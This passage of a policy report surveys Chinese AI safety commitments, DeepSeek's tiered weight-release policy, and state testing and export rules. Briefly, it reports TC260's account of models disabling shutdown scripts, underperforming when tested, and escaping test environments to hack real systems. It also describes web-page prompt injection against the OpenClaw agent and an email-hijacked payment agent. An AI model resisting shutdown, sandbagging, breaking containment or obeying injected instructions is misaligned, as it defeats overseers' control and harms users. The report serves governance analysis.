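Concordia AI's account supports the same conclusion, describing the five companies that joined by July 2025 as additions to the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek. Six months later, CAICT gave a total of 22 companies for the 2024 commitments and no separate total for the framework. This suggests a single list that grew, which DeepSeek would not have needed to sign twice. The evidence does not show that DeepSeek endorsed the new wording, but it gives little reason to think the company rejected it.

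### Commitments on AI agents

The AIIA addressed agents again in early February 2026, when thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter does not name the companies or describe the terms. The alliance held a plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The companies may have signed the commitments there.

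The February commitment was timely because OpenClaw, a popular agent program, was spreading quickly in China. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. The AIIA then began to collect good practices from cloud providers and run security tests on their services. These security problems are ordinary but serious, and the tests make the commitment worth more than it would be alone. But without the terms or the signatories' names, nobody can hold a particular company to what it signed.

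### The missed deadline

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework, so a company that wrote one but did not publish it has not fulfilled that promise.

None of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments when AI Frontiers looked in 2025, but Z.ai deserves more blame than MiniMax and 01.ai. The only commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework. Z.ai had almost nine months to do this and clearly failed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it still had no published framework two years after signing. MiniMax and 01.ai signed within days of the deadline and could hardly have written a serious framework in that time, although they could have published one later.

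It is much harder to show that a company has broken the AIIA commitments. Transformer complained about missing safety tests for V3.2, which DeepSeek released a year after signing. But DeepSeek had promised to red-team its models before release, not to publish the results, so the missing tests do not prove that it broke this commitment. Critics have a better case under the transparency commitment, because signatories agreed to disclose their safety measures proactively. Yet signatories may inform the public of risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a few lines in the terms of service might be enough.

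### What the companies disclosed to CAICT

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of what the signatories were doing, and in July it opened a website with the results. Eighteen companies took part, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of how Chinese industry manages AI risks. The site presents 43 practices under the six original commitments, covering safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

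Eighteen companies responded within seven months of the first signatures, and the practices they described match the subjects of their commitments. But they described only 43 practices, while one per company for each of the six commitments would have made 108. Concordia AI reviewed the website and found brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices, with little detail about any individual company. A reader could learn from them that companies in China red-team their models. To judge whether DeepSeek kept its commitments, the reader would also need to know which models it had tested, for which dangers and with what results.

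CAICT's study does not name the eighteen companies either, or the four of the 22 signatories that seem to have disclosed nothing. If DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, as defenders of its record say, that shows only that it contributed to a pooled list.

No one had checked the answers either. When CAICT launched the 2025 framework in July, it promised testing as well as disclosure. In January 2026 it still described verification as future work, saying the industry could use controlled trials and work with third parties to check that the disclosures were true and that the measures worked. It also admitted that Chinese industry had no agreed set of safety tests and that different institutions' results were hard to compare.

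The examples in CAICT's study show what Chinese companies tend to mean by safety. For basic red lines, the study cites Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites an American company, OpenAI, whose framework covers dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons and limits which models it may deploy. If a signatory had offered a comparable rule, the study would probably have included it. CAICT had been collecting Chinese practices for ten months by then and had good reason to publicize its members' work. It also had access to major companies, as the study acknowledges help from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile.

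CAICT also acknowledges that developers find it hard to put abstract principles into practice. In large companies, it says, AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and IT staff elsewhere in the group. Such a company may have kept its promise to appoint a safety team, but the team may not be able to delay a release.

These promises may lead to firmer requirements. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, with specific requirements for how companies organise the work, run their procedures and control dangers. As Singer pointed out, earlier AIIA pledges informed Chinese regulation, so the 2024 commitments may matter more as a basis for later rules than as promises that anyone enforced. That would be a success for the state's approach to oversight, but it would not mean that the companies had kept their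 commitments in the meantime.

### Western signatories

Western signatories have a mixed record too, and the leading American companies have since retreated from their pledges to pause. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers are not neutral, since the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, but the changes are on the public record.

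These companies may still be complying with the wording of the Seoul text. It lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it publicly explains why, so a company can raise a limit it finds inconvenient. The promise not to release a model above the threshold protects the public much less if the company raises the threshold whenever a model approaches it.

Even so, the American companies' failure differs from Z.ai's. Outsiders could see Anthropic and OpenAI weaken their rules because both had published the earlier versions, while Z.ai had published no thresholds to compare with later ones. This difference doesn't show that Z.ai is more careless, since a published rule that a company abandons under pressure may prevent no more harm than having no rule. But publication gives critics, employees and governments a chance to object before the change becomes routine.

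Whether a Chinese company signed a commitment has also been a poor guide to whether it would write such rules. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and the AIIA never required it to say when it would hold a model back. Yet its December 2026 policy requires frontier models to have a safety margin much like the condition agreed in Seoul. According to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek must record internally that a frontier model has this margin before publishing the weights, and the policy on its website is a summary.

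## Companies' own rules for releasing dangerous models

In June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers stopped collecting evidence, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. They may still have tested their models for dangers. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had run internal tests for severe risks posed by the most capable models. The newspaper relied on one unnamed source and noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such tests. Even if the source was right, nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

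In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to rule out stopping a model's release. He told investors that open source was an "unshakeable principle" and that even the strongest models would be open, according to Russian-language accounts of the meeting quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. He said he could see no benefit to ByteDance from keeping its model closed. Five months later, DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its strongest models.

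Actualno attributes the change to two developments. Models had begun to write code and operate software on their own, and in September the standards committee TC260 warned for the first time that the most powerful ones might get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The timing fits, but DeepSeek gives a more general explanation. According to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, it cites a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause large-scale harm.

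American companies were also accepting delays at the time. 刘 notes that on 18 November OpenAI described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. A company gives up less by promising restraint when its strongest rivals are slowing down too.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek's *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, a 12-page document on the company's website, covers four areas of risk. The first two are that AI will make cyberattacks easier for people who lack the skill today, and that it could help them design and develop chemical or biological weapons. The third is harmful manipulation, which DeepSeek defines as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale to change what they believe or do. The fourth is loss of control, which ChinaTechNews reports includes models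 that copy or improve themselves without human help.

This list is much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the AIIA text that DeepSeek signed in 2024. None of its four areas covers personal data or forbidden content, the usual concerns of Chinese compliance departments.

DeepSeek plans three types of test, according to 凤凰网. The first measures what a model can do, the second what it tends to do, and the third whether the safeguards work. To distinguish the first two, DeepSeek gives the example of a model that is able to deceive people but not inclined to. It also holds that the danger depends on the resources a model can use and where it runs, so the same model is less worrying in a chat window than with access to a company's servers and a budget.

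For a downloadable model, test results about its abilities matter most, because users can train it to stop refusing. DeepSeek's tests without service filters are closer to how people run a downloaded model than tests of its website would be, and Concordia AI's shutdown test suggests that the difference can be large.

Testing the model without filters does not show what a determined attacker could do, because the model is still trained to refuse some requests. A harder test would retrain the model to comply with every request and then measure its abilities. Press accounts of the policy describe only the test without filters.

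### Two approvals and three levels

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that approval to offer a model on the website or through the API (which lets other companies' software use the model) does not cover making it available for download. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model for months, or indefinitely, without publishing its weights.

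In each risk area, DeepSeek compares its model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it one of three levels. The level sets the conditions for release.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for online service | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The applicable safety assessment | The applicable safety assessment, with tests that leave out the service's filters |
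| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the red lines, safeguards and approval | The same, plus tests without filters and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | The ethics committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

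To assess a model against the red lines, DeepSeek estimates how much risk remains after it applies its safeguards. The safety margin is the distance between that risk and the red line.

Unlike the red lines, a level shows only how a model compares with other models, and it determines how closely DeepSeek must examine the model. A model can be at L3 and still be safe enough to release if the best models in the world are not yet very dangerous in that area. More seriously, if another company releases a dangerous open model, a slightly weaker but equally dangerous DeepSeek model would be at L1, where the rules require the least.

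This makes DeepSeek's rules depend partly on its competitors' decisions. For instance, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If that is the strongest open model in some risk area, it now sets the threshold for DeepSeek's extra checks.

### An example

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is several months behind the best American models on general benchmarks but is unusually good at attacking computer systems. The scores below are invented and show the share of difficult tasks a model completes in each risk area, so a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

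| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 57 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 25 | L1 |

The new model averages about 48 across the four areas, compared with 44 for the strongest open model and 61 for the leading closed one. Its mediocre biology score does not make its cyber skill less dangerous. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company determines the level separately for each area, and that a single L3 is enough to trigger the strictest conditions, even for a model like this one, whose average would put it at L2.

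DeepSeek would next turn off the service's filters and run the tests again. Suppose its red line for cyberattacks were a model that could break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without expert help. The new model finds the first weakness in most trials and sometimes gets further, but it never completes the attack. DeepSeek's experts have to decide whether that margin is wide enough. One might say yes, because the model always failed. Another might say that a skilled criminal could do the remaining steps by hand, or that a better program for directing the model might enable it to complete the attack next month.

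If the experts find a sufficient margin, DeepSeek records the finding, the ethics committee votes on the release, and the company can publish the weights. If the experts do not find a sufficient margin, 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. It could meanwhile offer the model online with filters if the separate assessment for online service found the risk acceptable.

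Removing the ability might also change the model's level. If further training reduced the cyber score from 66 to 38, the model would score below the strongest open model and be at L1 for cyber. It would also be less useful to defenders looking for flaws in their own systems. Attackers might be able to restore some of the lost skill with more training, so DeepSeek would need to check how easily they could.

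The example depends heavily on the choice of test. The model would have been at L2 if it had scored 64 in cyberattacks instead of 66, and a two-point difference on a test of this kind may be chance. Comparison with closed models is also difficult because DeepSeek can use its rivals' models only through their online services, which may refuse to attempt an attack. A refusal would make the rival look weaker than it is and push DeepSeek's model towards L3, although this error would be on the side of caution. DeepSeek could avoid it by using the scores that its rivals publish, but those results come from different laboratories and possibly different test conditions.

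### The ethics committee

A new AI ethics committee at DeepSeek decides on the release of L2 and L3 weights. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

硬件档案馆, a self-published column on the Chinese portal Sina, makes the best case for such a mixed committee. The people who build the model want to release it quickly, the safety team wants as little risk as possible, and the lawyers focus on legal limits. Each group would probably make a worse decision alone. A committee drawn from the whole company also keeps safety staff from being isolated, a problem CAICT found in large Chinese companies.

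But all of the committee's members work for DeepSeek, and several belong to teams that benefit from a release. If management wanted to publish a model before a competitor did, a safety engineer on the committee would have to oppose the people who decide her pay and promotion. The committee would be a stronger check if a safety engineer could block a release alone, or if outside experts had permanent seats instead of being invited only when DeepSeek sees a need.

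DeepSeek's committee also supervises itself to some extent, because it both carries out the policy and oversees how the company carries it out, according to 每日经济新闻. Duties are better separated lower down in the company. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that run safety tests to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This should make it harder for a release manager with a deadline to influence a test result, although both teams still work for DeepSeek.

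### What the public will see

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also promises that the model card for each future release (a document much like a system card) will state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. This would be an improvement on V3.2, whose system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests.

The promise is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether the next model's card includes the statement. The card could report that the model completed 66 of 100 attack tasks without filters, name the tests and describe where the model failed. It could instead say only that DeepSeek evaluated all four risks and found the margin sufficient. Either would seem to meet the requirement, but only the first would give outside researchers results they could test.

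DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the analysis behind a safety margin. Yicai Global reports that L3 releases require written internal records that others can trace later. Even if these records stay private, they have some value, because employees tend to be more careful when they have to sign a judgement, and an investigator could find out after an accident who approved the release and on what evidence. But they don't help a hospital or a bank decide whether to install the model. ChinaTechNews points out that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still have to run their own safety tests before using downloaded weights for high-risk purposes.

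### Judgement instead of numbers

In a passage that Actualno quotes, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest "mainly" on expert judgement about frontier safety and on the emerging international discussion. The company sets no fixed numerical limits, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation, particularly when a release is commercially important.

There are reasonable arguments for not setting numerical limits. Nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a real ability to make a weapon, so a precise limit could give false confidence. A company that wants to stay within a limit can also choose an easy test. Models outgrow tests quickly too, and DeepSeek would have to revise its limits each time.

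DeepSeek could have made its judgement easier to check without setting a numerical threshold for every danger. It could have named the tests it would use, said who counts as an expert, or described a result that would rule out a release. Without any of these, two competent groups could examine the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the policy. DeepSeek also promises no outside audit, so nobody independent has a right to check which group made the better case.

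Such a policy is most likely to fail when safety conflicts with commercial interests, which is why 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce rules they wrote themselves. One advantage of DeepSeek's policy in that situation is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to publish. An L3 model stays closed unless they can demonstrate a margin, so the rule favours keeping the weights private if the experts cannot agree.

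### Why DeepSeek still wants to publish weights

DeepSeek presents the policy as a way to keep releasing models openly. According to Exame, the company writes that the question is "rarely whether to release" a model but through which channel and on what conditions. АиФ adds that the company aims to manage risks without treating openness itself as a risk, and that the policy does not make any existing model closed source.

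DeepSeek argues for open weights partly on scientific and economic grounds, since researchers can study the models and companies can build products on them. According to 硬件档案馆, it also values letting users keep their data on their own computers and preventing society from depending on a few closed systems that might all fail or become unavailable.

The argument most relevant to safety is that open weights help defenders. A company that protects power stations, for example, may not want to send details of its network to an AI service abroad. With open weights, it can run the model on its own machines to search for flaws. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also expects the open-source community to build new safety tools. A policy based only on possible misuse would leave out these benefits.

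But attackers receive the weights on the same day as defenders. Defenders often need weeks to repair a flaw after they find it, while an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw. A staged release could help if DeepSeek first gave a model with strong cyber skills to the makers of widely used software, then published the weights after they had made repairs. The policy requires DeepSeek to consider a staged release at L2, but not to carry one out.

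Liang's promise to investors is now conditional, as АиФ observes, but this does not mean DeepSeek has become a closed company. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not named any model it will withhold. If it does withhold one, outsiders will be unsure whether its motives are commercial, as with Z.ai's delayed weights.

### Restraint without a written policy

Alibaba and Tencent also restricted their models in 2026, but without publishing rules like DeepSeek's. According to Actualno, both companies released advanced models with less ability to carry out cyberattacks. This goes further in one respect than DeepSeek's policy, which describes what the company will do with future models. Alibaba and Tencent had already made their models less useful to paying customers who test network security, because that work requires the same skills as an attack.

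How a company makes a model safer matters a great deal if it releases the weights, because others can then train the model further. If the company has only taught the model to refuse requests for attacks, the model still has the skill, and further training can bring it out. The company can instead leave material about attacks out of the training data, or train the model to lose the skill. Someone could still teach the model the skill again, but that takes considerably more expertise and computing power.

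Outsiders can test whether a model is bad at attacking computer systems, but they cannot easily tell why. Its maker may have reduced the skill deliberately or may have failed to build a stronger model. The best evidence would come from comparing the model before and after the company intervened, but normally only the company has both versions. Outsiders could still compare the model's attacking skill with its other software skills. If it writes and repairs complicated software as well as its rivals but fails at much simpler attacks, it is more likely that the company reduced the skill deliberately.

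Alibaba has also begun to treat its largest and smaller models differently. TechNode reported that the company withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November but released those of a much smaller Qwen4 model in early December. DeepSeek's levels might produce a similar outcome, with the strongest model available only online and a weaker one free to download. But Alibaba had published no rule requiring this, so it could release the weights of its next flagship without explaining what had changed.

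Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.4, with the weights last, gives the company a chance to find misuse while it can still withdraw the model. The plan would be more convincing if Z.ai had said which findings would make it stop the release, because without such a condition the stages may only delay it.

The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is the only legal obligation described here, but it applies to Z.ai's customers. Z.ai can waive the review or return to a permissive licence at any time.

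### Which restraints would last

None of these measures gives outsiders a legal right to stop a release. How much they constrain a company in practice depends on whether anyone would notice if it ignored them.

| Measure | What holds the company to it | What an outsider can check | Could the company reverse it quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's safety margin for L3 | Its own published policy | Very little, because the analysis stays internal | Yes, by judging the margin more generously |
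| DeepSeek's committee approval | Its own published policy | That the committee exists, if DeepSeek names its members | Yes, if the committee simply approves every release |
| DeepSeek's model-card statement | Its own published policy | Whether each new card contains it | No, its absence would be obvious |
| Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.4 | Its announcement | When each stage opens | Partly; the dates are visible but the assessment may not be |
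| Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 | Nothing; it binds the customers | The wording of the licence | Not the wording, but Z.ai could stop enforcing it |
| Reduced cyber ability at Alibaba and Tencent | Nothing published | The model's performance in attack tests | Yes, in the next model, until someone tests it |

DeepSeek's written policy is the most demanding, but its most important condition is among the hardest to check. The company could relax the policy without changing its text by choosing a different cyber test, comparing its model with a stronger rival or accepting a narrower margin, and the public would see only that the model had passed. DeepSeek also says its framework will evolve, according to 每日经济新闻. It has good reasons to update a policy about such a fast-moving technology, and anyone who saved the December version can check for changes to the text, but that comparison would not reveal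 a change in how the committee interprets it.

Alibaba and Tencent have not promised that their next models will also have reduced cyber ability, but researchers can download the open models and test them without asking permission. If a later open model were much better at cyberattacks, researchers could find out within days of its release, but not before.

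## Testing and supervision by the Chinese state

The Chinese government can demand a security assessment before a company launches a public chatbot, whereas independent researchers usually can't test a Chinese developer's model until it is released. The government can also suspend the chatbot after launch. It has much less control over a model that a company only publishes for download.

### Rules for public services

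The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses AI to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is true of almost any general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC.

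Companies largely assess themselves. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from about 2024, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that developers complete a self-assessment as part of registration. She said the requirements mostly follow a February 2024 technical document from TC260. The document sorts risks into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. Human testers check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer.

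A pass rate makes sense for offensive or politically forbidden content, where a few bad answers in a thousand do limited harm, but much less sense for weapons, where one accurate set of instructions may be all a user needs.

According to Ng, TC260 advised companies in the document to pay close attention to the severe risks of deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but gave no concrete tests for them. The first draft of the national standard based on the document left these risks out. Ng also pointed out that if regulators became concerned about such risks, they could use the existing system for them. For example, the CAC could ask developers to include tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons in the same self-assessment.

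Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who heads a university institute for AI governance, said in an interview that ChinAI summarised in March 2026 that Chinese regulation does not require frontier developers to carry out regular red-teaming. She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

After launch, a provider must remove illegal content, adjust the model so that it stops producing such content, act against users who break the law, and report these cases to the authorities. If inspectors ask, it must explain its training data and algorithms.

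The measures leave most penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Prosecutors can also charge a provider that has committed a crime. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law dealt with AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

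### Models without a service

The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the mainland public. A company that only uploaded weights to a download site would therefore appear to avoid both registration and the security assessment, although criminal and data laws would still apply.

The big Chinese developers also run chatbots in China, so they have to register anyway. But they register a service with its filters, and the downloadable model comes without those filters. If a bank in Shanghai builds a public chatbot on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, the bank is the provider and takes on the duties under the measures. If a bank in Brazil does the same for its Brazilian customers, nobody has duties under the measures for that chatbot.

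China's standards committee TC260 notes in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to audit them.

### The governance framework

TC260's framework is guidance, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the third version sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared that version under the guidance of the regulator, the CAC, and that one of the CAC's technical centres helped to write it. Companies have also contributed, and the Carnegie Endowment found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of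 the second version. Carnegie also suggested that the framework might become a basis for later policy.

The warnings about loss of control have become more specific each year. According to CNA, TC260 warned in the 2024 version that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 TC260 added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

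By 2026, TC260 could cite behaviour that people in the industry had reported. Some models had altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others had deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people need to watch whether this goes beyond what they can foresee and control.

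The framework is less clear about which models need the most attention. The second version introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In the third, TC260 grades risks by a system's setting, its intelligence and how widely people use it. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports five grades, with detailed rules for each industry. Because capability is only one factor, a very capable model that few people use might receive a lower grade than a less capable one used in every hospital.

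TC260 also has economic aims. It says that development and safety matter equally, but it calls innovation the "first priority". Its list of risks inherent in AI includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews reports that TC260's framework also covers threats to state ideology and cultural diversity. Beijing may have reasons to worry about all of these risks, but a company could do a lot of work on them without finding out whether its model can help someone attack a power station.

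The framework will affect companies mainly through the standards that follow it, and these have been slow to arrive. In January 2025 TC260 published a list of standards it planned to write for implementing the first version. Concordia AI reported that TC260 had not updated the list by April 2026, seven months after the second version came out. The third version followed five months later.

TC260 set up a working group for AI safety on 20 March 2026 and may now move faster. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to recognise test results across borders.

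The priorities that TC260 published a few days later were more conventional: the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None is specifically about biological or chemical weapons. Zhou is well placed to add those weapons to the list, since his laboratory helped write the red lines that DeepSeek cites. But the laboratory also builds models, and all five leaders of the group work for the state or a state-backed body.

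### Rules for agents

Officials have gone further with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA, it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should also know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

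For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might read a hidden instruction in an email and send money to a fraudster. Under the policy, the developer should be able to notice the strange payment, stop the agent and undo as much of the damage as possible. The same controls would help if an agent began to act against its operators for other reasons. But anyone who builds an agent on downloaded model weights can leave these controls out.

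A duty to improve is also hard to enforce, because it sets no minimum level that companies must reach. A mandatory standard could set one. China has begun to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. Under China's standardisation law, companies may not sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard.

The third version of the framework has an appendix on managing agents, which may show what TC260 has in mind. OhmyNews compares the appendix's approach to the way companies manage staff. Each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and it loses its credentials when the company retires it.

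On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. In a headline that month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had also raised biological risks.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has the best record of regular testing. Jeffrey Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and wrote in his ChinAI newsletter, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, that only CAICT's seemed to have regular updates.

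In July 2025 CAICT released an assessment of 15 open models for writing code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives some detailed results, which are more worrying than the "medium" ratings suggest. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks, which use carefully worded requests to get around safeguards. They resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

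These results are good evidence that Chinese state bodies test for more than forbidden content. CAICT looked for a severe risk, found it in models from three leading developers and published the figures. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, as ChinAI notes, so a hospital choosing a coding model could not simply look up whether CAICT considered it high-risk. The developers had also already released these models.

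CAICT's tests have varied in scope. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. On 10 February 2026, CAICT expanded the benchmark again. According to Concordia AI, the expansion added a part on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

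A benchmark only helps if CAICT uses it, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. Companies could register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests ChinAI lists include those for coding models, smartphones, agents and platforms for developing models. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. CAICT's first results of the year were for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents produced little harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

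In November 2025 CAICT explained that it prioritizes risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). CAICT thought this could do very severe harm but was unlikely to happen soon, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

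This is a reasonable way to set priorities if CAICT's estimate of likelihood is right. But CAICT made it ten months before TC260 described models breaking out of tests and hacking real systems. Those incidents did not involve artificial general intelligence, but they are a reason for CAICT to reassess how likely loss of control is.

More seriously, Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological or nuclear risks in the 58-page report, although CAICT's president had stressed them in public. CAICT acknowledged in the report that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

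### Limits on exporting advanced models

The commerce ministry, which oversees exports, has come closest to making legal duties depend on a model's abilities. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the ministry held closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June 2026. The options discussed ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), officials also discussed limiting funding for start-ups and making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence.

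The talks did not immediately stop open releases. Reuters reported on them on 7 July, and Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export rules. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, counts 40 technologies in the draft, 23 of them related to AI. Companies could not export technologies listed as prohibited and would need a licence to export those listed as restricted. Exporting a large model's weights, source code or design would require a licence if the model crossed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared these thresholds with existing Chinese models.

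| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Understates models that use only a few of their parameters at a time |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Ernie 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 | A company can build a model just below the limit |
| World top ten in a recognised ranking | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking, and a weaker but popular model could qualify |

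The first two thresholds give very different results because Chinese companies build models that use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of tokens in the training data. One of the Qwen3.8 models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses only about 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, far below the threshold. A model of the same size trained on the same data, but using all its parameters for each token, would reach 4.3 × 10²⁶, well above it.

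The third threshold could have odd effects because the ranking can be for popularity, training efficiency or safety as well as general performance. For example, a company could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

The rules would affect open models less than these thresholds suggest. They exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry has offered "automatic" licences for open-source technology. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an app or API, but putting a model on servers abroad would count as an export.

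It is less clear whether publishing weights for the first time also counts. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form asks about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Concordia AI seems to expect little disruption, since its headline described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

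The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Part of the draft export controls supports this. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the prohibited technologies include AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping test environments and copying itself. This is close to a legally binding red line, but it applies to exports, and ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. An export licence would not show that a model was safe for people in China.

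The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As of 20 November, when Akin published its analysis, the ministries had not decided which technologies the final rules would cover. But exporters already had to register any transfer abroad of a listed technology.

### Proposals for tiered rules

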